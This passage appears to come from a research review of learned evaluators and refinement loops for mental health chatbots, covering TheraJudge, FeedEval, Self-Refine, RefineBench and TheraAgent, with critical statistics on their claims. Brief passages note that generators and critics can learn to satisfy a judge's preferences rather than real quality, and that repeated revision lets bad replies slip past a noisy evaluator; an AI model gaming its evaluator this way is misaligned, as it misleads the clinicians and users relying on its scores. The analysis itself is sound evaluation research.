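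The paper's best-known result is that a chatbot trained on these preferences beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. Bias towards its own writing can't explain the result, because GPT-4o chose the other model's replies. But the chatbot had been trained to write what GPT-4o prefers, so it would have a high win rate with this judge whether or not therapists liked its replies. The only expert ratings of the chatbot come from the two therapists, who checked 200 of the model comparisons. The 87% describes the chatbot's replies, not the reward model's accuracy.

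A reward model trained this way is cheaper to run than GPT-4o, but it reproduces GPT-4o's systematic errors. The prompted judges in the CounselBench study mostly overlooked the harmful sentences that professionals flagged. If GPT-4o also overlooks such sentences when it labels pairs, the reward model will learn not to penalize them, and a check of 200 pairs may contain too few of them for therapists to notice the problem.

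### FeedEval

The best evidence that training can beat prompting on single items comes from education. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, trained small models of about 3 billion parameters to evaluate comments on student essays. They trained a separate evaluator for each of three qualities:

- Specificity is how much a comment refers to the essay itself. GPT-4o wrote three comments per essay and picked out the passages that each one quoted. A program combined the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay with the share of the essay that they cover, and the comment with the higher result became the preferred one.
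- Helpfulness is whether the student can act on the comment. The 14,000 training pairs came from existing collections, including comments written by people.
- Validity is whether the comment fits the rubric's description of the score the essay received. The evaluator learned to tell matching descriptions from ones belonging to a different score, using 99,000 examples based on text by GPT-4.

Three education experts then chose the better of two comments written by GPT-5.1. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the experts. The prompted judges' figures are for their best prompt, which included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

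| Evaluator | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3B, trained on general-purpose data | 64.4% | 65.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3B, trained on data about feedback | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

The accuracies and F1 scores that Chu and colleagues report imply that an evaluator could have been right on about 74% of the helpfulness pairs by always giving the same answer. Kappa corrects for this. The trained model's kappa for helpfulness was 0.62, and the same calculation gives about 0.1 for GPT-5.1. Training therefore gave a large advantage on this criterion even after the correction.

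In the third row, the same small model was trained on general human preferences or general reasoning data. It did about as well as the prompted judges and much worse than when it was trained on feedback. The gain therefore came mainly from the choice of data, which matters for anyone planning to buy or reuse a general reward model.

For specificity, however, the most accurate method was prompting GPT-4o to extract quotations and count them, the procedure that had produced the training labels. It agreed with the experts 89.2% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the trained model, which Chu and colleagues used because it was more efficient. As with the suicide-risk form, breaking a broad quality into things anyone can find in the text helped a prompted model a great deal.

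The evaluators also helped with revision. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each trait of an essay, and FeedEval picked the best and worst. A small language model then revised the essay twice, once with the best comments and once with the worst. Experts compared 300 pairs of revisions and preferred the one made with the best comments 70.3% of the time. Comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the benefit, since a system without FeedEval would use an ordinary comment.

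### Training or a better prompt

The TheraJudge study did not compare the two methods fairly, because only the small model was given expert ratings. It was trained on 8,000 rated replies, while the prompted judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, received a rubric but no rated examples, and nobody corrected their leniency. A developer with 8,000 ratings could put some of them in the prompt of a current model and use others to adjust its scores. FeedEval did give its prompted judges examples, but these helped only a little. With examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on helpfulness rose from 58.4% to 61.5%.

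Training might correct errors that remain after subtracting a judge's average bias. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied less than the experts', with a standard deviation of 0.60 points compared with 0.98, and subtracting a constant doesn't change that spread. Training can widen it, but this helps only if the scores rise and fall with the experts'.

Some developers may choose between a trained evaluator and a prompted judge for practical reasons. A clinic can run a 7-billion-parameter evaluator on its own machines, so patients' messages stay there. It can also keep the same version for years, whereas a company may change or withdraw the model behind a prompted judge. However, a prompted judge is easier to adapt to a new rubric because only the prompt has to change, while a trained evaluator needs new ratings and another round of training. For example, a psychiatrist who insists on an explicit disclaimer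 can add that rule to a prompt in a minute.

### New chatbots, languages and longer conversations

TheraJudge was trained on replies from nine chatbots, all released by early 2025, and from the counselling datasets. Newer chatbots may make different mistakes. For example, a fluent reply that subtly encourages a delusion may look like the training replies that experts rated highly. TheraJudge was also not trained on revised drafts, such as those from TheraAgent, the refinement system built around it.

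FeedEval provides some evidence that an evaluator can work on text from models it was not trained on. Its specificity evaluator was trained on comments by GPT-4o and still agreed well with experts on comments by the newer GPT-5.1. When Chu and colleagues rebuilt the specificity data with Llama 3 70B in place of GPT-4o, the new evaluator agreed with experts about equally often. The validity evaluator was trained mostly on text unrelated to school essays. But these evaluators check how a comment relates to an essay or a rubric, which probably varies less between models than the ways a reply can harm someone.

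Both systems learned from English text. Cultures differ in what they consider warm, intrusive or responsible mental health advice, as well as in vocabulary. A multilingual base model could produce well-formed scores for a message in Arabic or Japanese, but those scores could still reflect the standards of English-speaking raters. Detecting this would require ratings from clinicians who work in those languages.

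Applying the evaluator to longer conversations is an even larger step. Every training example in the TheraJudge study was one message and one reply, with a maximum length of 1,536 tokens, or roughly 1,100 English words. None could show a chatbot failing to account for something the user disclosed ten turns earlier, or agreeing a little more with a user's hopelessness each time. Each of those replies might deserve a 4 when read alone. Huang and colleagues' TherapyJudgeBench, in which experts annotate conversations, is closer to the test needed for these failures.

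## How a score or a critique becomes a better draft

A correct score helps only if the generator can use it to write a better draft (premise 3). Researchers have tested this step mostly on mathematics, code, essays and exam questions. Many of these tasks have a correct answer or a test that a program can run, so they can check a revision without relying on the judge that guided it.

### The loop step by step

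Most refinement systems follow the same procedure:

1. Draft: the generator answers the user's message.
2. Score: the evaluator scores the draft.
3. Stop or continue: if the draft meets the stopping rule, the system goes to step 6.
4. Feedback: the evaluator, or a separate critic model, tells the generator what it found.
5. Revise: the generator reads the message, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new draft. The system returns to step 2.
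6. Choose: the system sends the user one of the drafts.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) described an early version in which one language model wrote, critiqued and revised the drafts. When revising, the model also saw all its earlier drafts and feedback so that it could avoid repeating mistakes. The system returned the last draft, which is risky because a revision can be worse than the draft before it. Returning the highest-scoring draft reduces this risk, but only if the scores are reasonably accurate.

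### Kinds of feedback

The feedback at step 4 can range from one number to a paragraph of advice. The table shows four versions for the Qwen-3 reply in the worked case, using the experts' scores and an invented critique.

| Feedback | Example | What the generator still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 3.4 out of 5 | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Scores by criterion | Guidance 1, informativeness 2, empathy 4, and so on | What would raise the low scores |
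| Failed criteria | "Gives no meaningful direction" | Which step to suggest |
| Written critique | "Suggest writing down one worry when it comes" | How to add this without losing warmth |

More specific feedback produced better revisions in Madaan and colleagues' tests. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were smaller when the task was to speed up computer programs. It succeeded on 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none.

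Specific feedback can also be wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The generator misapplied good feedback in only 6%. A score alone can't mislead the generator in this way, but it leaves the generator to find the fault itself.

### Early results on self-correction

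Self-Refine's results suggested that models could often find their own faults. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, refinement raised scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies beat its first drafts in 74.6% of comparisons. Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's score rising only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

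*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-correction often made reasoning worse. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Under that stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%, mainly because the model no longer revised answers that were already right.

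Huang and colleagues also criticised the baselines in earlier work. A loop calls the model several times, so a fair comparison gives a simpler method the same number of calls. Using nine responses, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on the mathematics problems, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

The apparent benefit of refinement also depends on the first prompt. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, the model had to write text containing a long list of given concepts, and refinement had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt and got 81.8 from a single call. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. In any loop whose evaluator has a rubric that the generator has not seen, part of the apparent benefit may come from telling the generator what the rubric requires, which a developer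 could do in the first prompt without a loop.

### Newer models

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and language models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. The people, crowd workers without special expertise, improved on all three tasks. All five models in the main test got worse at predicting the rating that went with a film review, and their squared error rose by 5% to 29%. Most of them hardly changed on a multiple-choice mathematics task. Two newer models declined slightly on the mathematics task, GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

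The prompt caused part of the decline. The models were asked to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. When Tao and colleagues told them to revise only if they found a specific error, the film-rating results still got worse, but by less.

Tao and colleagues told the five models only whether their mathematics answer was right, and GPT-4o's accuracy after revision rose from 79.1% to 86.5%. Models told they were wrong corrected 17% to 41% of their errors. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have corrected 33%, so only two of the five models clearly did better than guessing. Models told they were right kept their answer at least 97% of the time. Much of an evaluator's benefit may therefore come from stopping models from changing acceptable drafts.

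Training can make self-correction work better, at least in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find errors in proofs and rewarded the generator for finding and fixing its own errors before submitting a proof. With a large amount of computation, the model achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The 2023 results, which came from models that were only prompted to check themselves, therefore don't show a permanent limit. However, a verifier can point to errors in a proof more often than in a reply to someone in distress.

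### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of different kinds of feedback, contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, humanities and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about ten on average. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems, but language models wrote most of them from reference answers, and the researchers then corrected them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the questions and considered 96% appropriate.

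Each of 34 models wrote an answer and could revise it until the fifth turn. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided whether to continue revising. In guided refinement, it received the checklist items its last answer had failed. GPT-4.1 judged all the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every checklist item.

| Model | First answer | Turn 5, self-refinement | Turn 2, guided | Turn 5, guided |
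|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 44.9 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |

Self-refinement changed every model's overall score by less than 3 points, although Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law. Guided refinement produced very large gains, except in the smallest models. Writing a good first answer and using feedback seem to be partly separate abilities, since GPT-5 started well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and finished well behind it.

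The guided scores show how well models follow a checklist. They probably overstate how much the answers improved, because the same judge used the same checklist to give feedback and to grade the result. Most of the checklist items came from reference answers, so feedback on a failed item may also have revealed part of the answer. An evaluator for counselling has no reference answer to draw on.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items their answers had failed. At turn 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro met every item in 75.8% of answers, compared with 31.3% without the checklist and 94.7% when told which items had failed. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% and 69.7%. The checklist alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from guided refinement. A fair test of what an evaluator contributes would compare refinement using its feedback with a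 generator that has the rubric in its prompt and the same number of attempts.

Lee and colleagues also showed the models only half of the checklist items. The models fixed most of the faults those items identified and few of the others. A generator is therefore unlikely to fix faults that its evaluator misses. This is a serious limitation if the evaluator resembles the prompted judges that listed different omissions from those clinicians had found.

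### Training critics by the revisions they produce

A critic can learn which feedback is useful by seeing what generators do with it. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, measured the utility of a critique as the share of the resulting revisions that a judge preferred to the original draft:

utility = (p₁ + … + p_M) / M

where M is the number of revisions and p is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Suppose five revisions follow the critique "Add one thing the person could try tonight", and the judge prefers four of them and calls the fifth a tie. The critique's utility is 4.5 / 5, or 0.9. If "The reply offers no next step" leads to three better revisions and two worse ones, its utility is 0.6. Training makes the first kind of critique more likely.

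The researchers collected four critiques of each draft and five revisions for each critique. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, compared every revision with its draft in both orders. For comparison, the researchers also trained critics the usual way, on the judge's preferences between pairs of critiques. The table gives results for a critic based on Llama 3 8B, averaged over five Llama generators. The mathematics scores are based on correct answers, and the last column is based on GPT-4's preferences.

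| Source of feedback | School mathematics, % correct | Competition mathematics, % correct | Preference for revision over draft, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 42.1 | 17.1 | – |
| The generator itself | 54.4 | 22.9 | 72.6 |
| Untrained critic | 58.1 | 25.4 | 75.8 |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 60.8 | 21.9 | 72.9 |
| Critic trained on revisions | 71.0 | 32.3 | 84.3 |

The critic trained on revisions did best on all three measures. Self-correction also helped here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' results, perhaps because these generators started with low scores and so had fewer correct answers to make wrong.

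The critique people prefer does not always lead to the revision they prefer. On question answering, human raters preferred the conventionally trained critic's critiques, 40.0% to 32.5%, with the rest ties, but they preferred the revisions made with the other critic's feedback, 47.5% to 37.5%. Yu and colleagues found that the conventional critic tended to analyse errors thoroughly but suggest vaguer changes.

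Asking clinicians to rate critiques may therefore be the wrong way to train a critic for counselling. They could instead compare each draft with revisions based on the critique, though this takes more of their time because each critique needs several revisions. If a language model makes the comparisons, the critic will learn to request whatever that model rates higher, which may include longer replies.

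### Selecting from several drafts

Selection improves the output without requiring the generator to understand any feedback. Suppose the generator writes eight drafts whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The evaluator's error on each draft has a standard deviation of 0.8, close to TheraJudge's typical error on a single reply. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of

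√(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94

The highest of eight values from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 1.42 × 0.94 = 1.34 points above the average score. Only part of this is real, because the top-scoring draft is usually both better than average and luckier than average. The real part is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality:

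0.5² / (0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.28

The true gain is 0.28 × 1.34, or about 0.38 points. The same calculation gives the gains for other numbers of drafts.

| Drafts | True gain | Gain according to the evaluator | True gain with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

With eight drafts, the noisy evaluator achieves just over half of the possible gain, so it is well worth using. But the gain in its scores is more than three times the true gain, and about one time in five the draft it picks is worse than the average draft. Going from 8 to 16 drafts raises quality by 0.09 points and the evaluator's score by 0.32 points.

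Errors that affect all eight drafts equally cancel out, so TheraJudge's error when choosing among them could be smaller than 0.8. The drafts may also be more alike than the example assumes, since they all come from one generator. If their true quality varied by only 0.2 points, picking the highest-scoring draft would improve quality by 0.07 points.

Scoring each draft several times helps if the errors differ from one run to the next. Averaging four independent scores would halve the error to 0.4 and raise the true gain to 0.56. But a single judge tends to repeat its mistakes across runs, so the actual benefit is probably smaller.

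Revising a draft may achieve more than selecting the best of several. In Madaan and colleagues' test, people preferred one refined output to all four unrefined outputs from the same model. Some systems do both. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes one for mathematical proofs. It starts with a pool of drafts and averages several scores for each. It then revises the highest-scoring drafts using their harshest reviews, adds the revisions to the pool, and repeats. Finally, it returns the highest-scoring draft in the pool, which may be one of the originals.

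### Why later rounds add less

Most of the improvement usually comes early. When Madaan and colleagues tested models on writing text from a list of concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round, then to 46.7 and 49.7. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) ran ten rounds of code revision with recent small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using feedback from running the code. All three models improved, mostly in the first three or four rounds, though each round added about the same cost.

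One reason is that the easiest faults go first. Another is that fewer drafts remain to be fixed while more good ones are exposed to damage. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this with two probabilities. Let α be the chance that a revision makes an unacceptable draft acceptable, and β the chance that it spoils an acceptable one. If Q is the share of acceptable drafts and the system revises all of them, the next share is

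Q′ = (1 − β)Q + α(1 − Q)

Suppose that each round of revision fixes an unacceptable draft with probability α = 0.4 and spoils an acceptable one with probability β = 0.1. If half of the first drafts are acceptable, the share rises to 65%, 72.5% and 76.3% over three rounds, with each gain half the size of the one before. The share approaches α / (α + β), which is 80% here. If 90% of the first drafts had been acceptable, the first round would have reduced the share to 85%. Revision with the same generator and feedback therefore helps only when the initial share is below that limit.

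Wu and colleagues measured ceilings of 95% in a favourable setting and 29% in a stress test with a deliberately mismatched prompt. Five rounds of forced revision by a 3-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 74.0% to 87.5% in the favourable setting and lowered it from 70.0% to 11.6% in the stress test. The stress test is harsher than normal use, and the models were small, but ordinary small models show a milder version of the problem. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), every extra round of forced code revision broke at least as many programs as it fixed. When the system stopped revising each program as soon as it worked, the total number of solved problems kept rising.

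### Fixing one criterion and damaging another

Revision can easily spoil an acceptable draft because the generator usually rewrites the whole text, including parts the feedback did not mention. When Madaan and colleagues had a model invent acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and reduce another, so they had the model score several qualities separately to let the system pick a balanced version. When DeepSeek-R1 revised its RefineBench answers without feedback, 19.1% of checklist items went from met to unmet between the second and third turns, while 8.1% went from unmet to met.

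A loop can make a revision less likely to weaken criteria the draft already meets by telling the generator which ones those are and scoring every criterion again after each revision. It could then reject any revision that lowers a score, but this rule is too strict when the evaluator is noisy. If each of seven scores has an independent 20% chance of dropping through error alone, the loop would reject 79% of harmless revisions. A more practical rule might forbid any drop in the safety score and allow small drops in the others.

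### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) criticises this rule because it ignores the content of the drafts, and proposes stopping when their meaning has barely changed for several rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests a similar rule, after finding that drafts soon change little under repeated revision. Both of these rules save money, but drafts can also converge on a bad reply. Letting the model decide when to stop can also leave a bad reply in place. In RefineBench, most models stopped themselves around the third or fourth turn, when even the best model met every checklist item in fewer than a third of its answers.

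A pass mark uses the score directly. Hammar and colleagues derive one by comparing the benefit of another round with its cost. Let x be the best score so far, x′ the best score after one more round, v the value of a point and c the cost of a round. The system should stop when

v × (expected x′ − x) ≤ c

The expected gain shrinks as x rises, so the rule amounts to using the same pass mark in every round. On 50 new coding tasks, the rule balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. The proof assumes that the system always keeps its best draft and that the score measures quality accurately, as it nearly does when the score comes from running the code.

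Each round of revision gives an unacceptable reply another chance to pass a learned evaluator by mistake. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes 20% of unacceptable drafts, its errors are independent, and the revisions fix nothing. After five drafts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Such a system would need a higher pass mark than one that scores each reply once, or it could send the reply to a person after two or three failures.

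Wu and colleagues tested a more cautious rule for unreliable judges. The judge gives eight yes-or-no verdicts on each draft, and a revision replaces the current draft only if it receives at least five more yes verdicts than the draft did. In one stress test, the judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and five rounds of forced revision cut accuracy from 80.3% to 5.7%. The cautious rule kept accuracy at 79.3%. In the favourable setting, the rule also rejected many real improvements, so accuracy reached only 81.0%, compared with 87.5% after five forced rounds.

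## What refinement loops have achieved in mental health support

Counselling replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so the most direct way to test whether a refinement loop improves them is to have clinicians rate drafts from before and after. Rahman and colleagues did this for TheraAgent, the loop they built around TheraJudge, in the fullest test so far of a learned evaluator in mental health support.

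### TheraAgent

TheraAgent divides each round of revision among four roles:

1. The evaluator, TheraJudge, scores the draft from 1 to 5 on the seven criteria.
2. The critic lists specific problems with clarity, tone, length or fit to the user's situation.
3. The coach writes a short suggestion for every criterion that scored below 5 and points to the part of the reply that needs changing.
4. The therapist, which is the generator, rewrites the reply using the critic's list and the coach's suggestions.

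For the Qwen-3 reply in the worked case, the critic might flag that the encouragement would suit almost anyone, and the coach might suggest adding one thing to try when a worry comes. Llama 3.1 8B writes the replies. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B serves as critic and coach, and TheraJudge is a trained version of the same Qwen model. The team chose a generator from a different model family to reduce the evaluator's bias towards its own style. The cycle runs up to eight times but stops early if the scores level off or pass a threshold. The system then keeps the highest-scoring draft.

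Rahman and colleagues argue that research on mental health chatbots has an "evaluation-action gap". Developers score, rank and filter replies, but a score alone does not improve a reply. Scores on separate criteria can show which part of a reply is weak, so that a revision can fix only that part. Other systems, such as TherapyGym, use scores to train the chatbot instead. Training can improve a chatbot's replies overall, but it will still write some bad ones, and a refinement loop may catch those before the user reads them.

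The team tested the system on 267 messages, chosen from 1,000 because they considered the first drafts weak. One clinician rated the first and final drafts blind. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Criterion | First draft | Final draft | First drafts rated 3 or below | Of these, raised above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.77 | 4.17 | 84 | 64 |
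| Informativeness | 3.94 | 4.57 | 49 | 47 |
| Relevance | 4.68 | 4.96 | 41 | 41 |
| Safety | 4.95 | 4.98 | 27 | 27 |
| Empathy | 3.97 | 4.54 | 55 | 53 |
| Helpfulness | 3.89 | 4.62 | 38 | 37 |
| Understanding | 4.63 | 4.97 | 38 | 36 |
| All | 4.26 | 4.69 | 332 | 305 |

The average rating rose by 0.43 points, and ratings that began at 3 or below rose by 2.45. Guidance was the hardest criterion to improve, where 20 of the 84 low ratings stayed low. The test is stronger because the ratings came from a person rather than from TheraJudge, whose scores the loop was designed to raise.

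### Where the gain came from

Low ratings made up 17.9% of the total by the paper's figure, so their average gain of 2.45 raises the overall average by about 0.44. That is the whole gain, so the other ratings stayed the same on average. Rahman and colleagues say in one place that acceptable responses remained stable and in another that high-scoring responses improved too, but the arithmetic supports the first statement. The team set out to build a loop that repairs weak replies and leaves good ones alone, and the result fits that aim, but it depends entirely on the 332 low ratings.

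Low ratings tend to rise even when nothing has improved. Every rating reflects partly the quality of the reply and partly chance, such as the rater's mood or a phrase that happened to grate. Chance is more likely to have lowered a 2 than a 4, so a second rating of the same reply will usually be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean:

expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

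where r is the correlation between two ratings of the same replies. The paper describes the rise of 2.45 as a 110% gain, which implies a starting average of about 2.2. If r were 0.5, a second rating of the same unrevised drafts would average about 4.26 + 0.5 × (2.2 − 4.26), or 3.2. The low ratings would have risen by a full point without any revision.

Regression to the mean probably can't explain the whole result. It would have moved low ratings up towards the overall average of 4.26, but they reached about 4.7. It would also have lowered the high ratings, which did not fall. Across a full set of replies these two effects cancel, so regression to the mean can't raise the overall average unless the team used the same ratings to choose the cases.

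Choosing cases for their weak first drafts creates a second problem, because the quality of a draft depends partly on chance. Suppose that every message has a 26.7% chance of getting a weak first draft. The 267 weak drafts among 1,000 would then be due to bad luck, and a new draft written without any feedback would be acceptable for 73% of those messages. Some messages are harder to answer, so the true figure is probably lower, but redrafting without feedback could still account for a large part of the improvement. The paper gives no rule for choosing the 267. The clinician rated most of them highly, giving 4 or 5 in 82% of the ratings.

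Rahman and colleagues argue that each conversation serves as its own control, because the clinician rated both drafts for the same message. This rules out that the final drafts answered easier messages. Finding out how a second draft would have scored without TheraJudge would require a control group.

In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026), human counsellors replied to clients who were resisting help and later revised their replies. Some saw scores and explanations from an AI evaluator, while a control group revised without feedback. Regression to the mean and the benefit of a second look should affect both groups equally, so any extra gain can be credited to the feedback. However, the same evaluator also scored the revisions, so the counsellors may have improved, or they may only have learned what it rewards.

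### The safety figures and the 96% agreement

The most striking claim about TheraAgent is that it repaired every unsafe draft, but the safety figures contradict each other. Rahman and colleagues report that 10.1% of first drafts, or 27, scored 3 or below for safety, that these drafts averaged 1.74, and that all 267 averaged 4.95. Even if every other draft had earned a 5, the overall average would have been

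(27 × 1.74 + 240 × 5) / 267 = 4.67

If about three of the 267 drafts were repaired, or roughly 1%, that would fit the averages before and after revision. But three whole-number ratings cannot average 1.74, while 27 can (47 / 27 = 1.74). Three repaired drafts would also be too few to produce the p-value below 0.001 that the paper reports for safety. The published figures are not enough to determine which number is wrong.

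The strength of this result depends heavily on how many drafts were unsafe. Using a 95% confidence limit, the loop's true failure rate could still be as high as about 11% if it repaired 27 out of 27 unsafe drafts, and as high as 63% if it repaired three out of three.

Rahman and colleagues also cite 96% agreement among three raters as support for the improvement. That figure covers only the final drafts, with scores of 1 and 2 grouped as inadequate and 3 to 5 as adequate. Nearly all final drafts were adequate, so the raters could agree often by chance. Three raters who each called a random 98.7% of replies adequate would all agree 96% of the time, since 0.987³ + 0.013³ ≈ 0.96. Rahman and colleagues add that at least two of the three raters always agreed, but this is guaranteed with three raters and two categories.

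Only one clinician rated the first drafts, so the agreement figure doesn't show whether a second clinician would have seen the same improvement. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed enough to make this a serious gap. The raters' qualifications are also unclear. The main text describes all three as licensed clinicians, but an appendix describes them as having graduate-level training and experience with patients, and mentions licences only for the two people who helped design the rubric.

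### What the evaluator added

To measure TheraJudge's contribution, Rahman and colleagues removed it, leaving only the critic and coach. This reduced the improvement by 0.21 points. Removing the coach instead reduced the improvement by 0.14 points, and removing both the critic and coach reduced it by 0.17.

GPT-4o, not the clinician, scored these comparisons. The same paper describes general-purpose commercial models as unsuitable for therapeutic assessment without special training. The 0.21 is on GPT-4o's scale, so it does not mean that TheraJudge accounted for half of the clinician's 0.43.

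TheraJudge guides the coach, helps decide when to stop the loop and picks the final draft, so removing it disables all three functions. Much of the 0.21 could come from picking the best of several drafts, which even a noisy evaluator can do fairly well without giving any feedback.

The TheraAgent team concludes that better mental health support comes from acting on evaluation "rather than relying solely on stronger generation", but it did not test a stronger generator. In Badawi and colleagues' dataset, which uses the same rubric, experts gave GPT-4o's single drafts an average of 4.76. TheraAgent's refined drafts averaged 4.69. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the raters and messages differed and TheraAgent's messages were probably harder. But a clinic choosing between a small model with a refinement loop and a single reply from a larger model would need to know which is better.

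*TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated system with the same name, gives clearer evidence that the quality of the judge matters. It uses a loop to write treatment plans in fields such as neurology and respiratory medicine. Its judge, also called TheraJudge, is prompted rather than learned, and DeepSeek-R1 both writes and judges the plans. The system stores each plan with its scores and critique, shows the generator the three best before the next attempt, and runs for up to ten rounds.

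The team tested several versions of the judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rules written by physicians, and used GPT-4.1 to apply the rules.

| Version of the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No judge, one plan | 41.15 |
| Plain judge | 48.50 |
| Judge with clinical criteria | 48.66 |
| Judge with expert-annotated examples | 50.62 |
| Judge with both | 52.36 |
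| Judge with both, plus retrieved medical guidelines | 45.96 |

The first two rows are a poor comparison because the version without a judge made only one attempt. The 3.9-point difference between the plain judge and the best one is more informative because only the judge changed. In a separate cost analysis, ten rounds took 20 model calls and about 12 and a half minutes, and cost 64 times as much as a single plan.

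On HealthBench, the judge was less useful when it consulted medical guidelines than when it did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between the guidelines and the benchmark's international cases. On Chinese case reports, giving the judge guidelines produced the highest-scoring plans. A loop whose judge follows one standard can therefore improve by that standard and do worse by another.

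The evidence for this judge's accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with HealthBench's, but the team gave it an ideal answer to compare each plan with, and no such answer exists when the loop plans treatment for a new patient.

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of their system in simulated conversations: one with no judge, one with a general judge given instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy, and one with a clinical judge that followed the motivational interviewing scheme. The general judge sent back only 0.39% of replies for revision, and its conversations scored almost the same as those without a judge. The clinical judge sent back 32.67%, and its conversations scored much higher on partnership and several other qualities with all five generators tested, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-6 Sol. These results are good evidence that a judge that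 passes nearly everything is useless in a loop, but weaker evidence that the clinical judge improved counselling, because the same judge scored the finished conversations.

*Using Llama-3 to Refine Psychotherapy in Silico* (Witte, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) had a similar problem despite good controls. Llama 3.1 played a therapist, a client and an expert supervisor through six sessions, and the team repeated the simulation five times. The client's satisfaction started at 30 out of 100 in every condition and rose more when the therapist received the expert's feedback than when it received none, or only vague advice such as "pay closer attention to the client's needs". The benefit therefore depended on the content of the feedback, not just on receiving it.

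But the expert and the client were instructed to consider nearly the same three questions: whether the therapist gave actionable advice, understood the client and set goals. The expert was in effect telling the therapist the client's criteria for rating the session. The simulated client also preferred revised versions of real therapists' replies to the originals, but this result has the same limitation. Witte and colleagues say that ratings by people are still to come.

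### What human raters preferred

Kim and colleagues collected the best blind ratings apart from Rahman and colleagues'. They showed each of 60 mental health professionals a conversation and one reply, without saying whether the reply was initial or revised. At least two professionals rated each reply. Average safety rose from 4.03 to 4.43, empathy from 4.09 to 4.37, and actionability (how easily the user could act on the reply) from 2.92 to 3.43. The study had far more raters than TheraAgent's, but again it did not include a group of replies revised without the judge.

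A clinician on the team also compared 48 revised replies directly with the originals and judged the revision better in 30 cases, about the same in 8 and worse in 10. A loop can raise the average rating while making about one in five replies worse, so developers need to look at individual changes as well as averages.

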